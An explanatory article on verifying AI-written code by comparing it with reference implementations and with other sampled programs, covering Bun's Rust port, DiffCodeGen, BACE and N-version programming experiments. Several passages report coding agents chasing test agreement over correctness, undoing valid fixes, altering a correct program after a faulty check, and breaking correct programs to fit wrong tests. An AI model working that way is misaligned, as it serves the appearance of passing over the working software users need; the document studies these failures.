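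Repeated testing alone wasn't enough to reach that rate. The agents got stuck at about 90% agreement because several bugs overlapped. Fixing any one of them made the test results worse, so the agents undid the fix. The contributors got past this by letting the agents add debugging output to both STAR's source code and their own, so that the agents could follow a single read through both programs and find the step where the programs diverged. The contributors also had to accept worse scores for a while. A tester without access to the reference's source code, as in MirrorCode, can't trace a read through the reference in this way.

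One recurring mistake was writing >= where STAR has >. The two differ only when the values are equal, so the error rarely showed in the output. If the values are the scores of two possible positions for a read, the mistake affects only reads with tied scores, and a filter that removes those reads may hide it completely.

### Checking the port of Bun with its existing tests

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger port. Bun, which runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs outside a web browser, consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig code. Anthropic's model Claude did the port in 11 days, with about 64 instances working at a time. Sumner has an interest in the port's success because he created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

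Each piece of code was written by one instance and reviewed by at least two others. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. But the main evidence came from Bun's existing tests, which are written in TypeScript and so can run on either version. On Debian Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the port after every test had passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the tests were really running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any.

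Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction that kept part of the development server up to date was inside an assertion. Zig always runs such an instruction, but the port used a kind of Rust assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, along with the instruction inside it. The debug build worked, so a tester could have found the problem only by running the release build.

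Another regression crashed Bun on a certain kind of text if the text had an odd number of bytes. A third reduced the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which would affect only very large projects. A fourth made a command that lists outdated packages print "oxfmtr" instead of "oxfmt".

A test suite like Bun's uses a reference indirectly. Its expected outputs are fixed in the tests, so it covers only the situations that somebody thought to write down. Running the old and new versions side by side on generated inputs would probably have exposed the byte-length crash quickly, since about half of randomly chosen lengths are odd. Exposing the filename limit would have required a project with hundreds of thousands of filenames. The RustQC team also found that many edge cases appeared only in full-sized datasets.

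Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has provided a further check by running on the Rust version since June 2026, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that the port is in wide use. This use is good evidence about the parts of Bun that Claude Code relies on, but weaker evidence about the rest.

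### When the reference is wrong

A comparison with a reference can't reveal a bug that both programs share. Bun's Rust port copied one from the Zig version, an off-by-one error in the table of long filenames, and both versions passed the tests despite it. The bug was discovered only because the port's lower limit made the faulty line reachable. The Rust version then crashed, where the Zig version could have written past the end of the table.

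If only the reference has the bug, the correct program fails the comparison. Suppose the old middle-value program were version C, which doesn't sort the list. A rewrite that sorted the list properly would fail on [3, 1, 2], and an AI agent told to make the two match would have to remove the sort. One of Bun's tests gave the program 25,000 nested tables and expected an error, because the old version would run out of memory for nested calls. The Rust version needed less memory per level and read the whole input without an error, so it failed the test.

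By Sumner's count, the new version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release. A strict comparison could show each fix as a difference, alongside any new mistakes. The tester can keep a list of accepted differences, but each entry should be as narrow as possible. For example, a rule that ignored every difference in Bun's coloured text would have hidden "oxfmtr" as well as the colour fixes.

Whether to fix or preserve an old bug is up to the owner. Other software may depend on behaviour that nobody intended or documented. OpenAI warns in its announcement of the field report that mature scientific software contains undocumented conventions that translating the source code can't reproduce. For a drop-in replacement, it is probably safest to reproduce the old behaviour first and correct it later in separate changes.

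HelixForge, a program that inserts known mutations into real DNA data, was written to replace BamSurgeon. BamSurgeon left detectable traces in the data it edited, so an exact copy would have been no use. HelixForge's developers first had agents repair some of BamSurgeon's faults, which gave them a more reliable reference. They could also check each program independently of the other, because they knew which mutations they had requested and how often each should appear. The average error in those frequencies was 0.076 for BamSurgeon and 0.034 for HelixForge. Comparing the two programs' outputs alone would not have shown that HelixForge was more accurate.

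The comparison code can be wrong too. An early HelixForge check measured whether the edited data was balanced between the two DNA strands, and it raised a false alarm because of how it sampled the data. The agents responded by changing the program, which had been correct. An agent that treats every failed check as a bug in its own code can damage a correct program, so a person should look at an unexpected difference before the agent changes anything.

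### Speed, memory and security

A program can return the same outputs as a reference implementation and still be too slow to use. Vagabond Research's *Your LLM Doesn't Write Correct Code. It Writes Plausible Code* examines an AI-written Rust version of SQLite, a widely used database engine. The Rust version has 576,000 lines of code, passes all its own tests, and reads and writes SQLite's file format correctly. But in a benchmark that looked up rows by primary key in a 100-row table, SQLite took 0.09 milliseconds and the Rust version took 1,815.43, about 20,000 times as long.

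SQLite stores rows in a tree sorted by an internal row number, so it can find a row in a few steps. If a user declares a column called "id" as the table's integer primary key, SQLite treats it as another name for that row number. The rewrite can also search the tree, but does so only if the query calls the column "rowid", "_rowid_" or "oid". For any other name, such as "id", it reads every row in the table. It still finds the right row, so comparing outputs would show no difference.

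Without the check, 100 lookups in 100 rows take about 10,000 row comparisons instead of roughly 700 steps through the tree. That is only 14 times as many, so the missing check can't explain the whole slowdown on such a small table. Vagabond Research lists other causes, including recompiling every query and copying data that SQLite reads in place. Even inserting rows in a single batch, which avoids the worst faults, took 298 times as long as in SQLite. The missing check matters more as the table grows, because the number of rows to read increases much faster than the number of steps through the tree.

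A reference makes this kind of fault easy to detect if the tester records running times. Running both programs on tables of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rows would show SQLite's time per lookup barely changing and the rewrite's rising steadily. Timings vary from run to run, so the limit for rejecting a program has to be loose, such as twice the reference's time. In this case, even a limit of 1,000 times the reference's time would have caught the fault.

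Testers also need to measure memory use separately. When Sumner had the old version of Bun bundle the same project 2,000 times in one process, each run leaked about 3 MB, and memory use reached 6,745 MB. The new version's memory use levelled off at 609 MB. A tester who compared only the bundled files would have missed this improvement, or the leak if the port had introduced it.

Security is harder to check against a reference. A faithful port can reproduce the reference's vulnerabilities, and a new vulnerability may not affect the output until an attacker supplies the right input. One of Bun's AI reviewers found code that released a block of memory while another library was still using it, then released it again. The code had compiled and looked plausible. After the merge, Sumner's team put the port through 11 rounds of AI security review and began fuzzing all of Bun's parsers, which read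 files and code. Over 100 billion runs, the fuzzing led to about 15 proposed fixes.

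## Comparing several AI-written programs with one another

A tester checking a new AI-written program usually has no older one to compare it with, but can ask the model for the same program several times. A language model chooses each word partly at random, so ten requests tend to produce ten somewhat different programs. The tester runs all ten on the same inputs and treats each difference in their outputs as a sign of error.

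Having a model write a short program a second time costs a fraction of a cent, far less than the second team of programmers that Weyuker and Davis's pseudo-oracle required. But the second program's mistakes are less likely to be independent of the first's.

### Error and incoherence

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this idea into a measurement. They treat the AI system as a random source of programs, so each request for a task draws a program Π from the same distribution. A test input X comes from an input distribution, ideally one that resembles real use. If f(X) is the right output for X, they define two probabilities:

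error: E = P(Π(X) ≠ f(X))

incoherence: I = P(Π₁(X) ≠ Π₂(X))

Here Π₁ and Π₂ are two programs sampled independently for the same task. The error is the chance that a newly written program is wrong on a random input, and the incoherence is the chance that two such programs give different outputs on a random input. Valentin and colleagues call both quantities "pointwise" because they concern one input at a time. A tester needs to know f to measure the error, but can measure the incoherence just by running the programs.

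Their main theorem is that I ≤ 2E. The proof is short:

1. If two programs differ on an input, they can't both return the right output, so at least one is wrong.
2. The chance that they differ is therefore no larger than the chance that the first is wrong or the second is wrong.
3. The chance that at least one of two things happens is no larger than the sum of their separate chances.
4. Both programs come from the same system, so each is wrong with probability E, and the sum is 2E.

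The average error rate of a system's programs is at least half the rate at which two sampled programs disagree. If two sampled programs differ on 10% of inputs, the system's programs are wrong on at least 5% of inputs on average. This minimum doesn't depend on the programs failing independently, so it holds even when they share mistakes, though the true error rate can then be much higher.

In the middle-value example, suppose the inputs are random lists of three distinct numbers. Version A is always right, and version C, which doesn't sort the list, is wrong on two thirds of them. A system that writes A 70% of the time and C 30% of the time has an error of 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.20. The probability that one of two samples is A and the other is C is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A and C differ on two thirds of lists, so the incoherence is 0.42 × 2/3 = 0.28.

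| What the system writes | Error | Incoherence | Minimum error implied by the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 70%, C 30% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| A 30%, C 70% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| C every time | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping the proportions of A and C more than doubles the error but leaves the incoherence unchanged, because incoherence doesn't depend on which version is right. A system that always makes the same mistake has zero incoherence.

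Disagreement between sampled programs is a good sign of occasional mistakes and of mistakes that vary, but a poor sign of one mistake that the system makes nearly every time. Let e be the chance that a sampled program is wrong on a particular input. If all wrong programs return the same output, two samples differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If no two wrong programs return the same output, they differ with probability 2e − e². For e = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.18 and 0.19, so it hardly matters whether the wrong outputs match. For e = 0.9, they are 0.18 and 0.99, so frequent mistakes cause much less disagreement when the wrong outputs match.

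### How many errors disagreement reveals

Valentin and colleagues tested the measure on 16 language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. Each model wrote 10 programs for each task in HumanEval and for each of 426 tasks from MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems written by crowd workers. The team generated 1,000 inputs per task by applying EvalPlus's mutations to the benchmarks' own test inputs. They avoided asking a model for starting inputs because its programs might do better on inputs it had suggested.

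For each input, they compared one randomly chosen program with the benchmark's reference solution to estimate the error, and two randomly chosen programs with each other to estimate the incoherence. These are the averages over the 16 models:

| | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 30% | 11% |
| Mean incoherence | 12% | 6% |
| Share of tasks with errors on which programs also disagreed | 69% | 66% |
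| Mean error on tasks with no disagreement | 19% | 5% |

Disagreement thus revealed a problem in about two thirds of the tasks where there was one. The paper's abstract describes this as identifying "about two-thirds of incorrect programs", but the detection rate is a share of tasks, not programs. If a model writes seven copies of version A and three of version C, one observed disagreement makes the task count as detected. The user then knows that something is wrong, but not which of the ten programs to discard.

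Agreement among the programs is only weak evidence that they are correct. On MBPP, programs for tasks without any disagreement were still wrong on 19% of inputs. Some of these apparent errors may come from the benchmark, since a short description can have two readings, and the programs may all implement one while the reference solution implements the other. Valentin and colleagues list ambiguous descriptions and incorrect reference solutions among the threats to their results. The theorem's minimum error, which is half the incoherence, was also far below the measured error. On MBPP, the minimum averaged 6%, while the measured error averaged 30%.

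Models differed widely from these averages. For Llama 3 8B, the weakest model on both benchmarks, disagreement revealed 94% of the MBPP tasks with errors and 92% of those in HumanEval. The rates were 48% and 30% for Claude 4 Opus, and 40% and 28% for Claude 4 Sonnet. On HumanEval, Claude 4 Opus had a mean error of 6.3% overall and 6.0% on tasks without disagreement, so the absence of disagreement gave a user almost no information.

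The method can work on good models. DeepSeek-Coder R1 had the lowest error on MBPP, yet disagreement revealed 65% of its tasks with errors there and 75% on HumanEval. The two Claude models both had low incoherence (below 1% on HumanEval), meaning that their ten programs for a task nearly always behaved alike, whether right or wrong. All 16 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so it would be worth measuring the two-thirds figure again before relying on it for a current model.

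Valentin and colleagues also ranked the models by the share of tasks with any error and by the share with any disagreement. The two rankings had correlations of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval, and they conclude that measuring disagreement can replace reference solutions when comparing models. That seems plausible for roughly ranking very different models. It would be risky for a leaderboard that developers compete on, because a model that always wrote the same wrong program would get a perfect score.

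### More programs or more inputs

A tester can look harder for disagreements by sampling more programs, running more inputs or raising the temperature, which makes the model's choices more random. Valentin and colleagues varied each in turn with GPT-4o, keeping the others at their defaults (10 programs, 1,000 inputs and a temperature of 0.6). The table gives the share of tasks with errors that disagreement revealed. The rates for the default settings differ slightly between experiments.

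| Setting | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 programs | 40% | 33% |
| 5 programs | 64% | 58% |
| 10 programs | 72% | 70% |
| 50 programs | 81% | 82% |
| 100 inputs | 68% | 66% |
| 10,000 inputs | 74% | 72% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 54% | 56% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 81% | 76% |

Going from 2 to 10 programs raised the rate by more than 30 percentage points, while using 100 times as many inputs raised it by only about 6 points. If all ten programs contain the same mistake, testing them on more inputs won't make their outputs differ, but an eleventh program might not contain that mistake.

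The extra programs are also the expensive part. Ten programs for every MBPP task cost $8.81, or about two cents per task, and fifty cost $43.95. Raising the temperature to 1.0 gave nearly the same detection rate on MBPP as fifty programs, for $9.07. This may overstate the benefit, because a higher temperature can make a model write worse programs, and some of the additional detections could be of errors that the higher temperature caused.

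The experiment probably understates what the inputs could reveal, because it ran only one random pair of programs on each input. The two draws could pick the same program, which happens a tenth of the time with ten programs. Suppose one of the ten programs is wrong on 1% of inputs and the other nine are always right. A random pair then reveals the fault with probability 0.01 × 0.18 per input, so 1,000 inputs miss it about 17% of the time. If the tester runs all ten programs on every input, the chance of missing it is less than 1 in 20,000. Short programs take very little compute, so there is little reason not to run them all.

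Valentin and colleagues write that their method "never produces false positives", but this follows from the theorem only if each task has one correct behaviour. The conference version, *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, explicitly assumes that each task has a correct program that always returns the same output for the same input. An informal request may not satisfy this assumption. If a system writes versions A and B equally often, its incoherence on lists of four distinct numbers is 0.5, and the theorem would imply an error of at least 0.25, even for a user who would accept either convention.

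### Choosing the program that behaves like most others

When ten programs disagree, the user still has to choose one. A common method is to group them by behaviour and take one from the largest group.

Choosing by agreement amplifies whatever the system tends to do, so it works if the right behaviour is the most common one. Suppose version A is right, and the system writes A 70% of the time and version C otherwise. A tester who samples ten programs, takes one from the larger group, and settles ties at random gets A about 90% of the time. If the system instead writes C 70% of the time, the same procedure gets A only about 10% of the time, compared with 30% for a single sample.

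He and colleagues call their version of the method DiffCodeGen. It works as follows:

1. The model writes 18 programs for the request.
2. A coverage-guided fuzzer runs one of the programs for a minute and saves inputs that reach new code.
3. DiffCodeGen runs all 18 programs on the saved inputs and records their outputs and errors.
4. It computes a distance for each pair of programs, which is the share of inputs on which they differ.
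5. It starts with each program in a group of its own and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance, until two groups remain.
6. From the larger group, it returns the program with the smallest total distance to the others in the group.

The model does little after the first step. For tasks that ask for a function instead of a complete program, a model also has to write a short script that turns the fuzzer's random bytes into arguments. GPT-4.1 nano managed this for about 94.5% of such tasks, and for the rest DiffCodeGen returned the program it had picked for fuzzing.

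He and colleagues tested DiffCodeGen on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems. On one set of 511 problems, it raised the share solved by GPT-4o mini from 40.9% to 54.4%, by GPT-4.1 mini from 64.6% to 73.2%, and by GPT-5 nano from 88.5% to 91.2%. Across all models and settings, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 13.5 percentage points. The team also tried to get more varied programs by changing the prompt in 18 ways, such as replacing words with synonyms or adding "I love ice cream" at the end. This usually did no better than repeating the same prompt.

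Most of the gain came from generating a few programs and choosing among them in a simple way. With GPT-4.1 nano, a single program solved 47.4% of the problems. Choosing among four programs raised this to 51.9%, among eight to 53.8%, and among eighteen to 54.4%. Returning the most central of all eighteen programs, without dividing them into two groups, solved 53.4%, so the grouping added only about one point.

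He and colleagues compared DiffCodeGen with two methods that make further calls to the model. The method they call majority voting has the model write test cases for each program, then chooses the program that agrees best with all the tests. SkyCoder has the model propose inputs for comparing programs in pairs. DiffCodeGen scored highest for six of the seven models, but with Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, majority voting solved 50.8% and DiffCodeGen solved 47.9%.

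DiffCodeGen has a clearer advantage in speed and token use. With GPT-4o mini, it finished the benchmark in 22 minutes, compared with 9.9 hours for SkyCoder. With Qwen2.5-Coder 7B running locally, it took 47 minutes, while majority voting took 2.7 hours. (The paper reports this as one fifth of the time, but 47 minutes is about 29% of 2.7 hours.) DiffCodeGen used 1.1 million input tokens, majority voting 6.9 million and SkyCoder 27.2 million. Most of DiffCodeGen's time was spent on fuzzing, which runs on ordinary processors without a language model.

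The team also tried giving the programs' inputs and outputs to GPT-4.1 mini, which scored each program from 1 to 10. This raised GPT-4.1 nano's result on a second set of problems from 46.4% to 50.9% but made no difference for GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-5 nano. GPT-4.1 mini is larger than GPT-4.1 nano, so it may have contributed knowledge that the smaller model lacked. The scoring used about 14 million tokens per benchmark run.

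The fuzzer explores only one program, so coverage can't lead it to special cases missing from that program. He et al. argue that which program is fuzzed should matter little because all the candidates should have the same meaning, but choosing among candidates is only useful when their meanings differ. The fuzzer also doesn't know the rules for valid inputs, so some of the differences it finds may be on inputs the problem excludes.

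### When the majority is wrong

He and colleagues acknowledge that DiffCodeGen may "confidently select an incorrect solution" if most of the programs share a misconception or the request is ambiguous. They report that the largest group contains correct programs for the vast majority of tasks.

Their own figures make that claim hard to accept for weaker models. When GPT-4.1 nano wrote the programs, the larger group contained at least 60% of them on 489 of the 511 problems, and at least 90% on 293. DiffCodeGen chose a correct program on only about 278 problems, so on more than 200 it chose a wrong program from a group that held at least 60% of the programs.

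A large group doesn't always mean that many programs agree. DiffCodeGen forms exactly two groups whenever any programs differ, so one very unusual program can leave seventeen others grouped together even if they also differ among themselves. A tester who uses agreement to measure confidence should look at the distances within the group as well as its size.

Starting with better programs helps, but they can still agree on a wrong output. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) checks model-written tests against a panel of programs already accepted as correct, and keeps a test only if every program finishes and returns the same output. The paper still describes one of its checks as measuring "panel agreement, not semantic truth", because accepted programs may share defects.

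Another voting rule excludes the program being tested from the vote. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), the tool TrickCatcher has a model write variants of a target program and runs them all on generated inputs. When some variants' outputs differ from the target's, it takes the most common of those differing outputs as the expected one. The rule can expose a fault that most of the variants share with the target, as long as a few variants avoid it. It can also flag a correct program as faulty. For example, if the target is version A and only one variant lacks the sort, the rule takes that variant's wrong output as the expected one.

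### Adding tests with uncertain answers

A system can also ask the model for complete tests, each with an input and the expected output. The expected outputs are less reliable than the inputs. *Nexus* (2025) had GPT-4.1 nano write tests from task descriptions and examined the incorrect ones by hand. On HumanEval, 89% of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected output and 11% had a bad input. This favours methods like DiffCodeGen, which need inputs but no expected outputs.

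Some systems use the tests anyway and look for agreement between programs and tests. CodeT (2022) groups programs that pass the same tests and favours groups with many programs and many passed tests. *B4* (2024) derives an approximately optimal rule for using tests to choose between programs, with a relative improvement of up to 50% over the best earlier rule in the hardest cases.

*BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) gives every program and every test an estimated probability of being correct, called a belief. It treats the one to three worked examples that competition problems usually include as certainly right, so unlike DiffCodeGen it needs a few known answers.

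Each program and each model-written test starts with a belief of 0.2. When a program passes a test, BACE applies Bayes' rule, which can be written in terms of odds (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong):

new odds = old odds × P(pass | program is right) / P(pass | program is wrong)

If b is the belief in the test, BACE uses these probabilities:

P(pass | program is right) = b + 0.1(1 − b)

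P(pass | program is wrong) = 0.2b + 0.25(1 − b)

A correct program always passes a valid test and has a 10% chance of passing an invalid one. An incorrect program has a 20% chance of passing a valid test and a 25% chance of passing an invalid one.

If a new program has a belief of 0.20, passing a test with a belief of 0.2 multiplies the program's odds by only 1.17 and raises its belief to 0.23. Passing a test with a belief of 0.9 multiplies the odds by 4.4 and raises the program's belief to 0.53. Failing the first test lowers it to 0.19, and failing the second lowers it to 0.03. BACE updates the beliefs in the tests in the same way, according to which programs pass them. It can also scale each update down so that the beliefs don't settle too early.

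The worked examples have a much stronger effect, because if a program fails one, BACE reduces the belief that the program is correct to zero. If the request for a middle value includes the example that [3, 1, 2] should give 2, BACE rejects version C even if nine of the ten programs are copies of it, whereas a majority vote would choose C. But if the only example is that [1, 2, 3] should give 2, version C passes.

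BACE starts with 10 programs and 20 tests and runs for ten rounds, revising the tests in some rounds and the programs in others. The model creates new programs by debugging an old one, rewriting it with a different approach, or combining two. When two programs pass and fail exactly the same tests, BACE uses differential testing to tell them apart. As in Mokav, the model receives both programs and the tests they pass, and writes a script that generates inputs likely to make their outputs differ. Each input that does so becomes two tests, one for each program's output, and BACE relies on its belief updates to determine which test is right.

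Silva and Perera use these differences mainly to keep the programs varied. When a test splits a group of programs that had looked identical, BACE keeps the best from each part, so correct programs are less likely to be lost when they are in the minority. They assume that at least one of the two new tests must be wrong, which again requires that only one output be right.

On 80 LiveCodeBench problems, with three runs per model, the average results were:

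| Model | One direct answer | CodeSIM | BACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 45.0% | 64.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 57.5% | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 11.3% | 24.2% | 29.6% |

CodeSIM, the strongest competing system, has the model plan a program and simulate it on examples without writing tests. BACE's lead over CodeSIM is convincing only with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. With the other two models, the lead is smaller than the variation between CodeSIM's own runs. A fourth system, AgentCoder, assumes its model-written tests are correct and repairs programs until they pass. With GPT-OSS-120b it solved 52.1% of problems, fewer than the model solved by answering once directly. Silva and Perera attribute this to wrong tests causing AgentCoder to break correct programs.

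They also tested BACE with parts removed on the 37 hardest problems, using GPT-OSS-120b. A direct answer solved 26.1%. Sampling several programs and keeping one that passed the worked examples solved 29.7%, and choosing the one that also passed the most model-written tests solved 33.3%. Repeatedly revising the programs, guided only by the worked examples, solved 41.4%. Adding a fixed set of model-written tests raised this to 44.1%, and the full system solved 49.6%.

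Repeated revision thus seems to have helped more than the tests did. The last step, from 44.1% to 49.6%, is a gain of about two problems. That step combined revising the tests with adding the differential ones, so the effect of the differential tests alone is unknown. Silva and Perera don't report token use or cost, but ten rounds of writing and repairing programs and tests are likely to cost far more than DiffCodeGen's eighteen samples.

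### Testing only where the candidates differ

If someone can supply the correct outputs for a few inputs, differential testing can help choose which inputs to ask about. In *Oracle-guided Program Selection from Large Language Models*, Fan, Ruan and colleagues (2024) look for inputs on which the candidate programs produce different outputs. They use fuzzing and symbolic execution, which analyses a program's code to find inputs that would make it follow a particular path.

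For the middle-value programs, two answers are enough. Asking about [3, 1, 2] separates C from the other two, and asking about [1, 2, 3, 10] separates A from B. More generally, each answer about an input on which the remaining groups disagree rules out at least one group, so a tester with k groups of programs needs at most k − 1 answers to get down to one. An ordinary test input might not help the tester choose, because all the programs might agree on it.

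The answers have to be right, though. If the tester asks a language model about [3, 1, 2] and it answers 1, that single mistake removes versions A and B and keeps C. Asking the user, as TiCoder does, is safer but takes the user's time. The search for inputs also tends to fail when a task has complicated rules for valid inputs. And if all the candidates return the same wrong output for an input, the tester never asks about it.

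## Why separately written versions fail on the same inputs

Engineers first used separately written programs to keep systems running, not to test software. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program from one specification. The system runs all the versions at once and uses the majority output. The method depends on the versions failing independently, meaning that an error in one version doesn't change the chance that another is wrong on the same input. If two versions each fail on 1 input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both would fail on 1 input in a million.

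Engineers soon applied the same reasoning to testing. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a common argument of the time that testers could treat an output as correct whenever two versions returned it. Two early experiments accepted matching outputs without checking them, so they could have missed any error that both versions shared.

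### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption. They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a Pascal program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points and evaluates 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It combines the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no values, the last of which is the launch decision.

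The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different 200 for each version, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had been through several million tests in an earlier project. A version failed on an input if it crashed or got any of its 241 output values wrong.

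Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed at once. If the failures had been independent, about 127 shared failures would have been expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson calculated that the observed number was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction.

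In some pairs of versions, almost every input that made one version fail also made the other fail. One of the Virginia versions failed on 2,297 inputs and one of the Irvine versions on 97, and they failed together on 94. Independent failures would probably not have coincided even once. If both versions had returned the same wrong values, a tester comparing them would have had little chance of noticing the Irvine version's errors.

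Many of the mistakes involved geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. If they do, the angle is 0 degrees when that point is at an end and 180 degrees when it is in the middle. More than one student forgot the second case. One version failed on 231 inputs because of this, and another failed on 37. The first version also failed on all 37.

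Versions that share a mistake don't always fail on the same inputs, though. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when a program compares numbers with limited precision. Their versions each failed between 71 and 206 times because of this, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times. Different mistakes can also cause shared failures. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson report that many of the faults behind shared failures looked unrelated and were sometimes in completely different parts of the programs.

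Knight and Leveson wrote the reply because Avizienis and several of his former students had argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. The critics cited their own six-version experiment, in which they had rarely found identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults can't show whether versions fail independently, since different faults can also make programs fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 versions, which used a development method close to the critics' own and again found that failures were not independent.

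Voting still helped. The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, while the average group of three, voting by majority, failed on 0.004%, an almost twentyfold improvement. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

### How differences in difficulty cause shared failures

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different programmers get the same parts wrong. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out how this would affect failure rates. They defined the difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), as the proportion of all the programs people might write for one specification that would fail on x.

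1. Draw two programs at random, independently of each other. On a given input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)².
2. Now draw the input at random too. The probability that one program fails is the average of θ(x), written E[θ], and the probability that both fail is the average of its square, E[θ²].
3. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Therefore:

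P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term, the square of the mean failure rate, is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The second term, the variance of difficulty, is zero if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult, and positive otherwise. So when difficulty varies across those inputs, two versions will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

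The derivation assumes that the programmers work completely independently, so their versions can fail on the same inputs even if nobody copies. It also applies to a language model given the same prompt twice, because the model generates each program without reference to the other.

For example, a system might write the middle-value program as version A 70% of the time and as version C 30% of the time. C is wrong on two thirds of random lists of three distinct numbers, so the difficulty is 0.3 on those lists and 0 on the rest, with a mean of 0.2. If two samples failed independently, they would both be wrong with probability 0.2² = 0.04. The actual probability is 0.06, because both samples are C with probability 0.09 and C is wrong on two thirds of lists. The extra 0.02 is the variance of the difficulty.

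Even very reliable programs can be far from independent. Eckhardt and Lee constructed an example in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the others causes at most 10% of programs to fail. The average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 4 inputs in 100 million, but the formula gives 6 in a million, roughly 145 times as many. A majority vote would need 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, instead of the 5 it would need if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty really varies from input to input, so these figures only illustrate how large the effect can be.

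Voting amplifies the most common behaviour, so adding versions can't keep the failure rate below the probability of drawing an input on which more than half of all programs fail.

The same quantities show what happens to a comparison of two programs. The probability that exactly one of them is wrong, which guarantees a visible difference if only one output is right, is

P(exactly one fails) = 2(E[θ] − E[θ]² − Var(θ))

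For a given failure rate, a larger variance therefore means fewer visible differences. For the mixture of A and C, the system's incoherence is 2(0.2 − 0.04 − 0.02) = 0.28.

### Using deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered programs written by different methods, each of which may find different inputs difficult. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the difficulties for two methods, the probability that a program from each will fail is

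P(both fail) = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance is positive if programs from the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. Suppose half of all lists are long. One method produces programs that fail on 20% of long lists and no short ones, and the other produces programs that fail on 20% of short lists and no long ones. Each program fails on 10% of all lists. If failures were independent, two programs from different methods would both fail on 1% of lists, but here they never fail on the same list.

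Littlewood and Miller therefore concluded that versions could in theory do better than independent ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that everything in their model depends on the covariance. The covariance isn't guaranteed to be negative, and a tester can't tell whether it is from how different the methods seem.

Two programs written by different methods fail together no more often than the average of the joint failure rates for a pair from the first method and a pair from the second. This is because (θ₁ − θ₂)² is never negative, so E[θ₁θ₂] can't exceed the average of E[θ₁²] and E[θ₂²]. The mixed pair may still fail together more often than two programs from the better method.

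Keeping teams apart also has a disadvantage. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Airbus used different software versions in several aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between software engineers and system engineers, and that communication helps to catch errors in the requirements. This objection is serious when the specification is informal, because a conversation with the user may prevent a misunderstanding that no comparison between isolated versions would reveal.

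### The same experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the original experiment forty years later. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it write, run and correct code. Ron and colleagues used five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, and 23 models. Each model wrote one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust, giving 69 configurations. The agents received the original specification, 15 worked examples and a function for comparing numbers, but no suggestions about algorithms.

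Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests. Most of the others failed in obvious ways, with 12 producing no usable program and 5 crashing immediately. Only 4 returned wrong output. Ron and colleagues ran the 48 accepted versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a Python reference program.

Twenty-seven versions never failed. At least two versions failed on 429 of the same inputs, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. This comparison understates the dependence because one very poor version failed on 10,469 inputs, and chance overlaps with it make up most of the 115. Without that version, we would expect about 31 shared failures if failures were independent, but at least 419 of the observed ones would remain.

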